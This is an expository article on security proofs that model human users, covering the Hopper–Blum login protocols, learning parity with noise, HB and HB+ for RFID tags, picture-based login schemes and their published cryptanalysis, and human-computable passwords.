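# Formal models of human users in security research

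## What it means to put a person inside a security proof

A security proof is a mathematical argument that an attacker with stated powers cannot achieve a stated goal if certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers write such proofs for encryption schemes, digital signatures and login systems, and in most of them every party is a computer. Some proofs also include a person who works out an answer in their head, passes a test that machines fail, chooses a password, or compares codes on two screens. The proof then depends on a human assumption, a statement about what people can do, will do or will choose. Such a statement has to be established by observing people rather than by mathematics.

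### How a security proof works

The method dates from about 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali wrote "Probabilistic Encryption". Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, estimates that roughly half of academic cryptography now follows the routine that grew out of it. The cryptographer first writes a definition, which sets out what the attacker, called the adversary, may do and what counts as success. The adversary may use any strategy within the stated limits on time and access. The cryptographer then specifies a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages between the parties. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any adversary that breaks the protocol into one that breaks something more basic, such as a cipher, or that solves a mathematical problem experts believe to be hard. This belief is called the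 hardness assumption. If it is true, the protocol is safe against every adversary the definition covers, including those using attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

For example, a customer might log in to her bank account over a tapped line by sending a password, a string of k random bits that she shares with the bank. An impostor who has heard nothing can only guess the password, and succeeds with probability 1/2^k, but one who has listened once succeeds every time, because the customer sends the same password at each login.

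The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *CSCI 5440* (2020), a course in cryptography, turns this attack into a game with two phases. In the learning phase the adversary receives the records of q genuine logins, and in the validation phase it tries to log in as the customer. A scheme is secure if no adversary within the limits wins with more than a small, stated probability. Sending a password is insecure under this definition even when q = 1.

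A challenge-response protocol does better. The bank sends a fresh random question, the challenge. The customer combines it with the shared secret and returns the answer, which the bank checks by doing the same calculation. In the Hong Kong course both sides use a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key. Let the challenge and the answer each be m bits long, and suppose that some adversary wins the game with probability p after watching q logins. The last challenge is random, so the chance that it repeats one of the q earlier ones is at most q/2^m. If the adversary wins on a challenge that isn't a repeat, it has produced the correct output of the function on a new input. So the adversary can predict the function with probability at least p − q/2^m, while blind guessing would succeed with probability 1/2^m. If no program within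 the limits can beat blind guessing by more than ε, then p is at most ε + (q + 1)/2^m. With 20-bit challenges and a thousand observed logins, (q + 1)/2^m is about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves it.

So far the adversary has been passive, meaning that it only listens. An active adversary can also alter messages or send its own, as the owner of a fake bank website does. The challenge-response login withstands an adversary who poses as the bank and sends the customer challenges of its choice, because a good pseudorandom function stays unpredictable even then. But it doesn't withstand a "man in the middle", who passes the bank's challenge to the customer and her answer back to the bank. No login protocol withstands this attack unless the designer assumes something more about the line.

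The *Glossary* of login terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats a network as open to active and passive attacks at any point unless the text states otherwise. Passwords remain in use largely because network connections are now protected. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow a password on its own at the lowest of three levels of assurance, but only over an encrypted channel on which the user's software has checked the server's identity. At the two higher levels, the login must also resist an attacker who replays old messages.

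### Where a person breaks the pattern

The proof for the challenge-response login covers the customer only if she can compute the pseudorandom function, which her laptop can do for her. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols* (2001), Hopper and Blum considered users without a laptop they trust, such as a traveller who has lost their luggage or a shopper who has forgotten their wallet. Existing protocols that strengthen a weak password require calculations "far beyond the abilities of most humans", so the designer has to find a function that is easy enough for a person but still too hard for an attacker with a computer.

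Hopper and Blum defined the user as a program, H, which exchanges messages with the computer's program, C. Cryptographers model every party this way, which obscures how people differ from programs. H does what its code dictates on every run, so a theorem about H can be proved without studying how H behaves. To apply the theorem to a real user, somebody must also show that she behaves like H. Hopper and Blum conceded that the field had no well-defined model of human computation from which to prove this. They thought intuition would be enough in many cases, and empirical evidence in the rest.

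Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues took a stricter position two years later in *CAPTCHA*, writing that a claim that people can carry out a test "can only be proven empirically". Both papers therefore call a protocol or test human-executable when a stated share of people can carry it out at a stated success rate. These figures depend on who the people are. Von Ahn and colleagues note that colour-blind users may do badly on a test that requires telling colours apart, and they expect results to vary with native language too.

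Hardness assumptions are unproved too, but human assumptions are worse, partly because they fail differently. A hardness assumption is about all possible programs, and one published algorithm can refute it for everybody. A human assumption is about a population, and it can be true of nine people in ten, or of volunteers in a laboratory but not of customers in a hurry. An adversary can also make a human assumption less likely to hold by changing what the person sees, but has no similar way to make large numbers easier to factor.

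Carlos, Martina and colleagues observe in *A Proposed Framework for Analysing Security Ceremonies* that protocol designers also routinely assume users will behave as expected, and rarely write that assumption down. Their example is TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Analyses of TLS assume that the browser already holds the key of an authority that vouches for each site. When no such authority vouched for a site, most software of the time let the user accept the site's certificate on the spot. The defence against a man-in-the-middle attack then depended on the user's judgement of a technical document. The analyses did not cover this step because it takes place between a screen and a person.

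Having a person among the parties makes security easier in one way, because an eavesdropper learns from logins and people log in slowly. Hopper and Blum estimate that a user would take decades to log in a million times, so a protocol for people need not resist the astronomical numbers of observations that cryptographers usually plan for.

### Four jobs for a person

A person in a security proof can have any of four jobs: computing, passing a test that machines fail, choosing a secret, and following rules or making checks. The job largely determines what goes wrong when the assumption about the person is false.

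Research on people who compute goes back at least to *Human Identification Through Insecure Channel* (Matsumoto and Imai, 1991), which proposed a login scheme suited to what people can memorise and process. The user might be at the terminal of a central computer, or hold a smart card they can reach only through a vending machine. The scheme was good for a small number of logins. As Hopper and Blum point out, an eavesdropper could efficiently work out the secret after watching a number of logins proportional to the secret's length, and the same was true of two successors from 1995 and 1996. In 1997 Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas gave the user a printed transparency to help, which a thief could copy. If people are worse at the computation than the designer assumed, the harm falls mainly on honest users, who cannot log in. The secret is safe unless they resort to scraps of paper or borrowed phones.

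A person who takes a test that machines fail needs no secret. In *Verification of a human in the loop*, a 1996 manuscript, Naor suggested that a web service, before processing a request, should set a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs fail in a substantial fraction of cases. Naor thought this could also help against junk mail. Von Ahn and colleagues credit the manuscript with some of the crucial ideas, though they found no concrete test or formal definition in it. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical system, which used distorted letters to stop programs from registering web pages automatically. Such tests were later called CAPTCHAs. A computer generates and grades them, most people pass, and current programs should fail. Their security depends on an assumption about software as well as one about people, so it can fail as programs improve, even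 if people don't change.

Choosing a secret is a much more familiar job, but it is easy to overlook in the mathematics. NIST's guidelines describe a password as a memorizable secret that the user typically chooses. The customer's password in the example above was a string of random bits, and the impostor's odds of 1 in 2^k came from that randomness. People do not choose passwords at random, and an impostor can try the popular ones first. A random four-digit PIN gives an attacker one chance in 10,000 per guess. If one customer in fifty picked 1234, trying it once on every account would open one account in fifty. The theorem would still be correct, but it would apply only to customers who pick at random.

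Other proofs need the user to follow a rule or check something, such as looking at a picture before typing a password. Interest in the user's role came partly from engineers. Udell (2005) quoted a rule that an identity system must define the human user as "a component of the distributed system". Udell connected this rule with the term "ceremony", which Carl Ellison of Intel credited to his colleague Jesse Walker. A security ceremony is a protocol described together with the people who take part in it and what they see and do.

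In 2008 Sebastian Gajek and three colleagues published a proof that included such a user. Carlos and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt at formal verification with a human party. Radke, Boyd and colleagues describe the login in *Ceremony Analysis*. The user types the bank's address, the browser opens an encrypted connection, and the bank sends a picture that the user knows. In the formal model, the user performs an action named "recognise", which returns true or false. If it returns true, the user types the password.

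Radke and colleagues then listed ways in which a real user could depart from the model. On a slow connection, someone might type the password before the picture appears. An attacker could send a grey box with a red cross in it, which looks like a failed download, and many people would probably carry on. The attacker could also leave out the picture, since nobody has told the user to expect one. The theorem still holds within its model. Radke and colleagues argued from the design and did not run a trial of that login, so it remained unknown how many users would fall for the grey box. They recommended re-examining what any proof that involves a person assumes about that person.

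### Three questions about a human assumption

Researchers can test an assumption about what people can compute by asking people to do the computation and recording how many succeed and how long they take. The results are good evidence about people like those who took part, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

An assumption about users needs to hold in ordinary use and under attack. Volunteers in a study have usually come to do the task the researchers set them, whereas a customer has come to pay a bill and the login is in the way. Radke and colleagues give designers the rule that if the only route to a person's goal runs through a security decision, the person will take that route, and an attacker can build such a route. A high success rate among cooperative users in a study therefore doesn't show what the same users would do in front of a forged page.

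When an assumption about a user fails, the failure can go unnoticed and be hard to repair. A customer who cannot work out the answer will complain the same day. A customer who picks a popular password, or who types it underneath a grey box, sees nothing wrong, and the bank may not notice either. Repair is also harder than in mathematics. A designer who fears that attackers can factor 1024-bit numbers can switch to 2048-bit numbers, as von Ahn and colleagues note, but no designer can double a customer's memory or attention. The designer can only train people, give them an easier task, or remove the task. NIST has chosen to remove it in the case of fake websites. It defines phishing resistance as protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in), and requires that protection at its highest level of assurance.

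## The Hopper–Blum login protocol

Hopper and Blum's 2001 paper presents two login protocols for a person without a device, both meant to be used many times with the same secret. Protocol 1 has a security proof against a passive adversary. Protocol 2 is meant to withstand active adversaries too, but Hopper and Blum gave only a heuristic argument that it does.

### The definition of human-executable

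Hopper and Blum described the burden on the user with three numbers, (α, β, t). A protocol is (α, β, t)-human-executable if at least a fraction 1 − α of people can do the user's calculations within t seconds, without help or mistakes, with probability greater than 1 − β. Hopper and Blum suggested (.1, .1, 10) as an ultimate goal, which means that at least 90% of people could finish the calculations correctly within ten seconds more than 90% of the time.

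Hopper and Blum rated their own protocols at about (.9, .2, 300), meaning that one person in ten could log in, would succeed four times in five, and might need five minutes. They said the protocols were clearly not practical as a replacement for existing logins, but offered them as evidence that a usable protocol might exist.

A separate definition requires the computer to accept with probability above 0.9 when the user has the right secret, and with probability below 0.1 when the user has a wrong one.

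### A login in Protocol 1

The user and the computer share a secret set of k positions in a string of n bits. In each of m rounds, the computer sends n random bits. The user counts the 1s at her secret positions and replies 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. With probability η, a fixed number below one half, she deliberately gives the wrong answer. The computer accepts her if at least (1 − η)m of her answers are right.

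Suppose n is 8, the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7, and a login has four rounds with η = 1/4, so three right answers are enough.

| Round | Challenge | Bits at positions 2, 5, 7 | Right answer | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110110 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 01101001 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11001110 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 (deliberate error) |
| 4 | 00011011 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The computer counts three right answers and lets the user in. Hopper and Blum suggested that real users work with decimal digits. The user adds the digits at her secret positions and sends the last digit of the total. When she is supposed to make an error, she sends a random digit instead.

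In the setting that Hopper and Blum later tried on people, a login had seven rounds with η = 1/7, so six right answers were enough. Eight of the 128 possible strings of seven bits pass, so an impostor who knows nothing has a one in 16 chance of guessing correctly. The paper's Theorem 1 puts the chance for m rounds at no more than e^(−2m/3), which is below one in a hundred when m is 7, so the printed bound is wrong. Adding rounds doesn't fix it. An impostor who had to get every bit right would succeed with probability 2^(−m), or about e^(−0.69m), and 0.69 is so close to 2/3 that any real allowance for errors soon pushes the chance above the bound. If the answers are decimal digits instead of bits, the exact chance is about one in 156,000, lower than the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

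### Why the user has to make mistakes

If the user always answered correctly, an eavesdropper would learn one linear equation from each answer. Let the eight unknown bits of the secret be x1 to x8, where 1 marks a secret position. In the first row of the table, x1 + x3 + x4 + x6 + x7 is odd. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, solves such a system once there are about as many equations as unknowns. For n = 200, the eavesdropper would need to observe about thirty logins of seven rounds each.

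Deliberate errors defeat this attack because adding equations also adds their errors. A sum of s equations is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. With an error rate of η = 1/7, a sum of twenty equations is correct 50.06% of the time, so it carries almost no information. The eavesdropper could instead pick 200 recorded answers and hope they are all correct, but they would be only about once in 25 trillion tries.

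Recovering the secret from such records is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). Hopper and Blum conjectured that no efficient program can solve it for randomly chosen cases. The problem is NP-hard, but that shows only that some cases are hard, assuming P ≠ NP. Michael Kearns provided better evidence by proving that no algorithm that uses only statistical averages over the data can solve it efficiently. Nearly all known methods for learning from noisy data can be rewritten to use only such averages. The best general algorithm known in 2001, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, needed numbers of steps and observed answers that both grew as 2 to the power of roughly n/log n.

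Hopper and Blum give a two-sentence proof that Protocol 1 is secure against a passive adversary if LPN is hard. They reason that an eavesdropper sees only challenges and answers, and so can obtain the secret only by solving LPN. This skips a step, because an impostor needs to answer new challenges, which might be possible without knowing the secret. The missing reduction comes from work that Avrim Blum and three colleagues published in 1993. It shows that an attacker could recover the secret using any program that can impersonate the user after watching her. To test whether position i belongs to the secret, the attacker replaces the bit at position i in each recorded challenge with a coin flip, leaves the answers alone, and gives the program the altered records. If position i isn't in the secret, that bit never affected an answer, so the altered records look genuine and the program performs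 as well as before. If position i is in the secret, the answers are unrelated to the altered challenges, and the program can only guess. Repeating the test for each position reveals the whole secret.

Juels and Weis, in *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols*, also found a gap in this argument. Reusing one set of records makes the trials depend on each other, and the program might then no longer succeed. They repaired the argument by using fresh records for every trial, which requires many more records. For a 224-bit secret and η = 1/4, by their formula, even a program that never fails yields an LPN solver that needs about 240,000 times as many records and is guaranteed to succeed only once in 224 attempts. Their proof also covered only a single round. Katz and Shin (2006), in *Parallel and Concurrent Security of the HB and HB+ Protocols*, pointed out that no one had yet proved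 how security grows with the number of rounds when every round uses the same secret, and they supplied the proof. This established the theorem for a whole login, five years after Hopper and Blum had called it obvious.

The completed proof assumes that the user's errors are random and independent. A user who always lies in round three protects nothing, because the eavesdropper can discard that round. Lying exactly once per login, in a round picked at random, is also insecure because the errors are not independent. In the binary version, the eavesdropper can add up all seven challenges and all seven answers. The total of the answers is wrong by exactly one, so flipping it gives an error-free equation, and about 200 logins reveal a 200-bit secret. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014) lists producing random numbers in one's head among the protocol's demands. *A New Human Identification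 Protocol and Coppersmith’s Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm* (Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2010) makes the stronger claim that most people cannot send a wrong answer with probability 1/7. It gives no data for this, but the opposite view had no data behind it either.

### The Coke machine experiment

Hopper and Blum attached a computer running Protocol 1 (n = 200, k = 15, m = 7 and η = 1/7) to the Coke machine in the lounge of their computer science department. Students and faculty could use the system as often as they liked, and a web page explained it. Anyone who logged in got a free Coke. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts and succeeded in 155, or 79%. A successful login took 166 seconds on average, and a failed attempt took 171.

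From this Hopper and Blum concluded that, for some share α of people left out, the protocol is human-executable with a failure rate of .25 and a limit of 160 seconds. The data don't quite support that. Only 79% of attempts succeeded, and the successful logins took 166 seconds on average. For 75% of all attempts to succeed within the limit, about 94% of the successful logins would have had to finish inside 160 seconds. The claim is also weak because α could be close to 1, which would leave out almost everyone. The participants were members of a computer science department who chose to do mental arithmetic in return for a drink, so their results can't show what share of the public could do the same, and the figure of one person in ten remains a guess. Hopper and Blum didn't report how many users had memorised their fifteen positions and how many had written them down.

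The cause of the failures is also unclear. A user who adds perfectly but makes a deliberate error with probability 1/7 in each round will make two or more errors in 26% of logins and be rejected. With decimal digits the figure is 22%, because a digit chosen at random is sometimes correct. The protocol's own noise could therefore account for all the failures in the lounge, or users could have made only one deliberate error per login and added arithmetic mistakes. Either way, the tested setting falls short of the paper's requirement that the computer accept genuine users more than 90% of the time. Katz and Shin traced the problem to the threshold. If the computer tolerates only the expected number of errors, honest users will often exceed it. A higher tolerance would let in more honest users but also more people who are guessing.

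### What it costs to find fifteen positions

The proof applies to a secret drawn at random from all strings of n bits, in which about half the positions count. Nobody can add up a hundred digits per round, so Hopper and Blum gave the user only k positions. There are about 10^22 ways to choose 15 positions out of 200. In the decimal version, about 30 answers, or five logins, contain enough information to identify the right choice despite the noise. After that, only the amount of computation needed to find the secret protects the user.

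An attacker can find the secret set without trying all 10^22 possibilities. In a "meet in the middle" attack, she lists every set of half the size, works out what each would contribute to the recorded answers, and looks for two sets whose contributions add up to the right answer in most rounds. Moni Naor pointed out to Hopper and Blum that this works despite the noise. The number of steps is roughly the number of ways to choose k/2 positions out of n. For n = 1000 and k = 19, which Hopper and Blum gave as an example of ample security, that is about 2^78 steps. For the setting on the Coke machine it is about 2^46, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in 15 hours. The paper's usability figure therefore comes from a weaker setting than its security figure, and the people in the lounge did not have to find 19 positions among a thousand digits.

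Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang then reduced the number of steps in the attack, using a method that Don Coppersmith had devised for another problem. If the n positions are arranged in a circle and a window covering half of the circle slides round it, the window must at some point contain exactly half of the secret positions. The attacker can then search for one half of the secret inside the window and the other half outside it, so each search covers n/2 positions instead of n. For n = 200 and k = 16, this reduces the attack from 2^46 steps to 2^37 for each window tried. About one window in five will work, so the attacker may need to try several. At a billion steps a second, each window takes three minutes. By the same formula, the larger setting drops from 2^78 steps to about 2^68.

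The danger for a human user is the short list of secret positions that keeps the sums manageable. Progress on solving LPN itself matters much less. Juels and Weis estimated in 2005 that the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman would need about 2^56 steps for a random 128-bit secret with η = 1/4, and 2^80 for one of 224 bits. Attacks have since improved, so designers now use about 768 bits when they want an attack to take 2^128 steps. But the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm needs nearly as many observed answers as steps, and a person who takes 24 seconds per answer will never supply 2^56 of them.

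### Attackers who send their own challenges

Protocol 1 is insecure against an active adversary, who can pose as the computer and send the same challenge repeatedly. The user's errors are random, so the majority of her answers is almost certainly right. With η = 1/7, the majority of 15 answers is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. Repeating this for about 200 different challenges gives the attacker 200 error-free equations, which he can solve for the secret by Gaussian elimination. The attack would take some 3,000 answers, or twenty hours of the user's time, but the protocol does not require her to watch for repeated challenges.

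Protocol 2 therefore has no deliberate errors. Its secret consists of k pairs of positions in a string of digits. The user adds up the smaller digit from each pair and sends the last digit of the total. Hopper and Blum called the problem of recovering such a secret "sum of k mins". An attacker who repeats a challenge now gets the same answer and learns nothing. The attacker can still learn from altering a challenge slightly, because if changing a single 9 to a 0 changes the answer, that position is in the secret.

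To prevent this, Hopper and Blum gave the challenges a pattern that an attacker would break by changing only a few digits. The computer sends ten-by-ten squares of digits. For each square, it picks three random digits a, b and c, and the digit in column x and row y is the last digit of ax + by + c. The user first checks that every square follows such a pattern, which Hopper and Blum thought people could learn to do on sight. She works out the digit at each secret position from other digits in the square instead of reading it directly, so a local change has no effect. She then computes the sum for a first set of pairs and compares it with a secret digit. A challenge that the attacker made up passes this test one time in ten. She answers, using a second set of pairs, only if the challenge passes. Otherwise, she must stop, report an intrusion and get a new secret.

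When Protocol 2 uses nine squares, twelve pairs in each set and six rounds, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the answers. The user has to do at least 576 additions and find 144 minimums. On the Coke machine, adding 15 digits in each of seven rounds, or 98 additions in all, took 166 seconds. At that pace, 576 additions would take 16 minutes, not counting the time spent checking patterns. Hopper and Blum thought Protocol 2 was unlikely to be practical and did not try it on anyone.

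A secret in sum of k mins is also safe for only a limited number of logins. An attacker who sees a challenge knows the smaller digit of every possible pair in it. In a method called linearization, the attacker treats each pair as a separate unknown, equal to 1 if it belongs to the secret and 0 if not, so that every answer gives a linear equation. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for n = 900 about 405,000 answers, or 67,000 logins, determine the secret. That is more logins than most people need in a lifetime, but for other protocols the limit was unknown. *On the Linearization of Human Identification Protocols* (Asghar, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2015) rewrites two of them as linear systems in a similar way, which limits how many logins one secret allows.

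### Can a better protocol exist?

Hopper and Blum argued that their design was close to the best available trade-off, for protocols of this kind, between the attacker's work and the user's. They modelled the user as a finite automaton, a machine that reads the digits at its k secret positions one after another and has only Q possible states. For a person keeping a running total of one digit, Q is 10. At the end, the machine gives one of d possible answers. The attacker runs the machine forwards over every possible first half of the secret and notes the state it reaches, then works out for every possible second half which states would lead to the observed answer, and looks for matches. This takes about n^(k(1 − log d/(2 log Q))) steps. When Q equals d, as in both of their protocols, the exponent is k/2, so the attacker only has to guess half the secret. If the user could carry a two-digit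 total and still answer with one digit, the exponent would rise to 3k/4, but the sums would be harder. Fewer possible answers would also raise the exponent, but the protocol would need more rounds.

Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang tried to enlarge Q without making the user's arithmetic harder. In their protocol, the digits at the secret positions tell the user how far to move across a grid, and she answers with the digit on which she lands. Her state is now one of 200 places on the screen, which she can track by eye. They estimated that the improved attack would take 2^61 steps against this protocol with k = 15, compared with 2^37 against Protocol 1. They also estimated that each login would take 213 seconds, extrapolating from the Coke machine without testing any users, and advised changing the secret after about 340 logins. The limit that Hopper and Blum found is therefore real, but it depends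 on whether the user keeps her running total in her head or on the screen.

Coskun and Herley (2008), in *Can “Something You Know” be Saved?*, approached the question from the user's side and reached a more general negative answer. They considered any login that relies on memory and mental calculation alone while spyware records the screen and the keyboard. Their analysis depends mainly on how many bits of the secret go into each answer. If the number is small, a candidate secret that is nearly right matches the user's answers more often than an unrelated one. For example, if the secret has 80 bits, ten of which determine each answer, and there are four possible answers, an unrelated candidate agrees with the user 25% of the time and a candidate with twelve wrong bits about 41%. The attacker tries random candidates until some agree unusually often, changes them one bit at a time, keeps the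 ten best, and repeats until the answers match completely.

The defence is to use more of the secret in each answer, but Coskun and Herley argued that this demands too much of people. By their count, each bit of the response takes at least one yes-or-no decision for every further bit of the secret it uses. A login that resists guessing needs a response of about 20 bits, so at one decision a second, a one-minute login can use only four bits of the secret per bit of response. With five bits, an 80-bit secret was recovered after ten observed logins. They gave the time this took as 58 minutes in one place and 58 hours in another.

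Coskun and Herley's hill-climbing attack does not work on Protocol 1. A candidate secret with 14 of the 15 positions right produces answers that agree with the true ones no more often than chance, so the attacker cannot tell that she is close. In exchange, Protocol 1 requires nearly three minutes of arithmetic, the burden Coskun and Herley predicted for a scheme that resists their attack. In *When are Identification Protocols with Sparse Challenges Safe?*, Asghar and Kaafar (2015) calculated how many observed answers the attack needs and confirmed that it is practical when ten bits or fewer enter each answer. With 15 bits out of 80, the climbing stage never succeeded in their simulations as long as the attacker saw no more answers than their formula allows. They suggested that devices might use the larger numbers of bits if people could not manage them.

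### A chip takes the user's place

Juels and Weis had already made that substitution. They noticed that a cheap radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, the kind of chip that might replace a barcode, is much like a person in that it can't store long passwords or carry out long calculations. Such a tag could spare at most about 2,000 logic gates for security, while even a compact version of the standard cipher AES took about 5,000. Protocol 1, which they called HB, needs only a few simple operations per bit. It also needs random errors, which people are bad at producing but a tag can get from electrical noise in its circuit.

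Juels and Weis then changed the protocol to withstand an attacker who sends challenges to the tag. In HB+, the tag and reader share two secrets, x and y. The tag first sends a random string b, and the reader replies with its challenge a. The tag computes the parity of a at the positions in x and the parity of b at the positions in y, adds the two, and flips the result with probability η. An attacker can choose a, but the part of the answer that depends on b changes every time and hides the part that depends on x. Juels and Weis proved that anyone who can impersonate a tag after questioning it in this way can solve LPN. They remarked that Hopper and Blum may have passed over this improvement because it is unsuitable for people, who would have to invent a long random string in every round.

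The proof did not cover an attacker who sits between a genuine tag and a genuine reader and sees whether the reader accepts. Henri Gilbert, Matthew Robshaw and Hervé Sibert showed in 2005 that this attacker can easily break the protocol. She adds the same fixed pattern to every challenge during a login. If the reader still accepts the tag, the pattern overlaps x in an even number of positions, and if the reader rejects it, the number is odd, so each login gives her one error-free equation about x. Juels and Weis replied that in a casino or a supply chain a run of failed logins would raise an alarm, and that their model was meant for systems that detect attackers in this way. Katz and Shin added that such an attack is hard to mount on chips that work only at short range.

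Later work also used noisy equations in login protocols for devices with few resources. Monteiro, Kahatapitiya and colleagues (2020) built one such protocol in *Foxtail+*, and their experiments showed some of its limitations compared with protocols based on block ciphers such as AES.

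## Picture secrets and passwords computed in the head

Hopper and Blum's users needed nearly three minutes of arithmetic to log in. Pictures were a possible alternative, since people recognise familiar images with little effort. At the 2006 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Daphna Weinshall of the Hebrew University presented two login schemes in which the secret is a set of pictures. The schemes were meant to be safe even if spyware recorded everything the user saw and typed.

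### Finding a path through pictures

In Weinshall's "high complexity" scheme, the computer shows 80 pictures in a grid of eight rows and ten columns. The user has memorised 30 of them. She starts at the top left and moves down from a picture if it is one of hers, and right if it isn't, until she leaves the grid. She then types the number, from 0 to 3, shown at her exit point. A login has 11 rounds, so an impostor who guesses has about one chance in four million of logging in.

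Here is a smaller grid for a user whose secret pictures are the cat, the tree and the boat:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | cat | lamp | shoe | 1 |
| Row 2 | fish | tree | cup | 3 |
| Row 3 | key | boat | hat | 0 |
| Bottom edge | 2 | 0 | 1 | |

She moves down from the cat, right from the fish, and down from the tree and the boat. She leaves the grid under column 2 and answers 0.

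An eavesdropper doesn't see the path, but the answer still rules out many secrets. If the cat, the fish and the key were all secret, the path would have ended at the 2, so at least one of them is not. In *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme*, Golle and Wagner turned every observed answer into conditions of this kind. They assigned each picture a true-or-false variable for whether it was secret, and each square in each round another for whether the path crossed it, then wrote the rules of movement as conditions linking these variables. They gave all the conditions to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy them all.

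After 60 observed rounds, or six logins, the solver found the secret in 102 seconds on a desktop computer. With 100 rounds it took seven seconds, because the extra conditions narrowed the search. Any attacker needs at least 37 rounds, since choosing 30 pictures out of 80 gives about 73 bits of secret and each answer reveals at most two. The attack needs few more rounds than this minimum.

Weinshall's "low complexity" scheme did no better. The user memorises 60 pictures out of 240. Each round shows a list of 20 pictures with a 0 or a 1 beside each, and she reports whether the bits beside the first and last of her secret pictures in the list differ. Given 250 rounds, about 12 logins, Golle and Wagner's solver found the secret in less than a second. With 150 secret pictures out of 600, it still needed only 800 rounds and 2.6 seconds. Golle and Wagner accepted that a large enough secret would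 defeat their solver, but expected that it would be too large for users to memorise.

Neither scheme had a reduction. To write one, a designer would have had to name the problem that an eavesdropper must solve. For the grid, that problem is finding 80 true-or-false values that satisfy a list of error-free conditions. Like LPN, it is NP-hard in general, but the designer would also have needed evidence that lists from real logins are hard to solve with only 80 unknowns, and trying a standard solver would have shown that they aren't. Golle and Wagner pointed out that Hopper and Blum's protocol depends instead on LPN, which other researchers had already studied at length. Even with a reduction, the designer would still have had to work out safe sizes separately. Protocol 1 has a reduction, but an ordinary computer could still break it at the setting used on the Coke machine.

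### A secret map from pictures to digits

In *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, Jeremiah Blocki, Manuel Blum, Anupam Datta and Santosh Vempala kept the pictures and added a proof. The user memorises a random digit for each of n pictures, where n might be 100. A question consists of 14 pictures in positions 0 to 13. If x0 to x13 are their secret digits, the answer is

x13 + x12 + x(x10 + x11 mod 10) mod 10,

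where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The pictures in positions 10 and 11 therefore tell the user which of the first ten pictures to include in the sum.

In one example, position 10 shows lightning, whose digit is 9, and position 11 shows a dog (3). These digits add up to 12, so the user looks at position 2, which shows cartoon characters (7). Position 12 shows a man standing on a globe (4) and position 13 shows a kangaroo (5). The total is 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, so she types 6.

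Ten such questions produce a ten-digit password. The computer draws them at random when the user opens an account, stores them where anyone can read them, and shows the same ones at every login. An attacker who steals a password from a poorly secured website therefore learns the answers to all ten. The user doesn't have to make deliberate errors, but has to trust the computer to show the right questions. An attacker who could choose the questions might extract the whole secret from a number of answers roughly proportional to n.

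### How many leaked answers the secret can survive

Blocki and colleagues defined security by a forgery game. The attacker sees m random questions with their answers, then receives the questions for a new password, and wins by getting every digit right. They proved that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing while m stays below about n^s(f). The proof assumes the conjecture that no efficient program can recover even a rough version of the secret map from so few answers.

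The security exponent s(f) is the smaller of two numbers, one for each of two ways to attack the function f. The first way is to look for statistical patterns. Each answer is a sum of three secret digits, so an attacker who knows any two of the 14 digits still finds all ten answers equally likely. Knowing the right three, such as x0, x12 and x13, makes one answer more likely than the rest. The exponent for this attack is half the number of digits needed, or 3/2.

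The attacker's other method is Gaussian elimination. If several questions have the same pictures in positions 10 and 11, they all point to the same position, and their answers are plain sums. Only about one question in n² has a given pair there, and the attacker needs about n such questions, so this method takes about n³ answers. The smaller of the two methods' exponents is 3/2, which for n = 100 gives 1,000 answers, or 100 stolen passwords.

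Blocki and colleagues proved that any statistical algorithm needs about (n/log n)^(3/2) examples. Such an algorithm gets only a limited summary of each fresh example and never examines a question and its answer in full. This is the same sort of evidence that Kearns had supplied for LPN, and it does not cover Gaussian elimination.

The next step is to prove that forging passwords is as hard as finding the secret. Given a program that forges ten-digit passwords, the attacker runs it on nine questions he has already seen answered and one new question, placed at random among them. If the program gets any question before the new one wrong, he discards the attempt. Otherwise he keeps its answer to the new question, which is right more often than chance. From many such answers he can reconstruct part of the map.

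The theorem guarantees the attacker only a tiny part of the secret. For a secret of 100 digits and a program that never gets a digit wrong, the theorem's formula implies that the attacker obtains a map with at least 22 correct digits about once in 9,000 attempts. Writing down 100 random digits would do as well about once in 3,200 attempts. The guarantee becomes meaningful as n grows, but for a secret that a person might memorise, it is no better than random guessing.

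Blocki and colleagues therefore also attacked the scheme directly. They gave a constraint solver, a relative of the SAT solver, up to two and a half days on a quad-core desktop computer:

| Secret digits | 50 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23.5 hours | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 | not tried | not solved | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
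| 50 | not tried | not tried | not solved | 7 hours |
| 100 | not tried | not tried | not tried | not solved |

They skipped cases that were harder than one the solver had already failed on. The solver recovered a secret of 26 digits, one per letter of the alphabet, from five stolen passwords in a day. That is well below the 133 answers that n^(3/2) gives, so the exponent is a poor guide at small sizes. The solver did not recover a 50-digit secret from 1,000 answers, which is more than most people's accounts could ever leak. But the solver was general-purpose, and Golle and Wagner's experience suggests that a better choice of solver or encoding could change the result.

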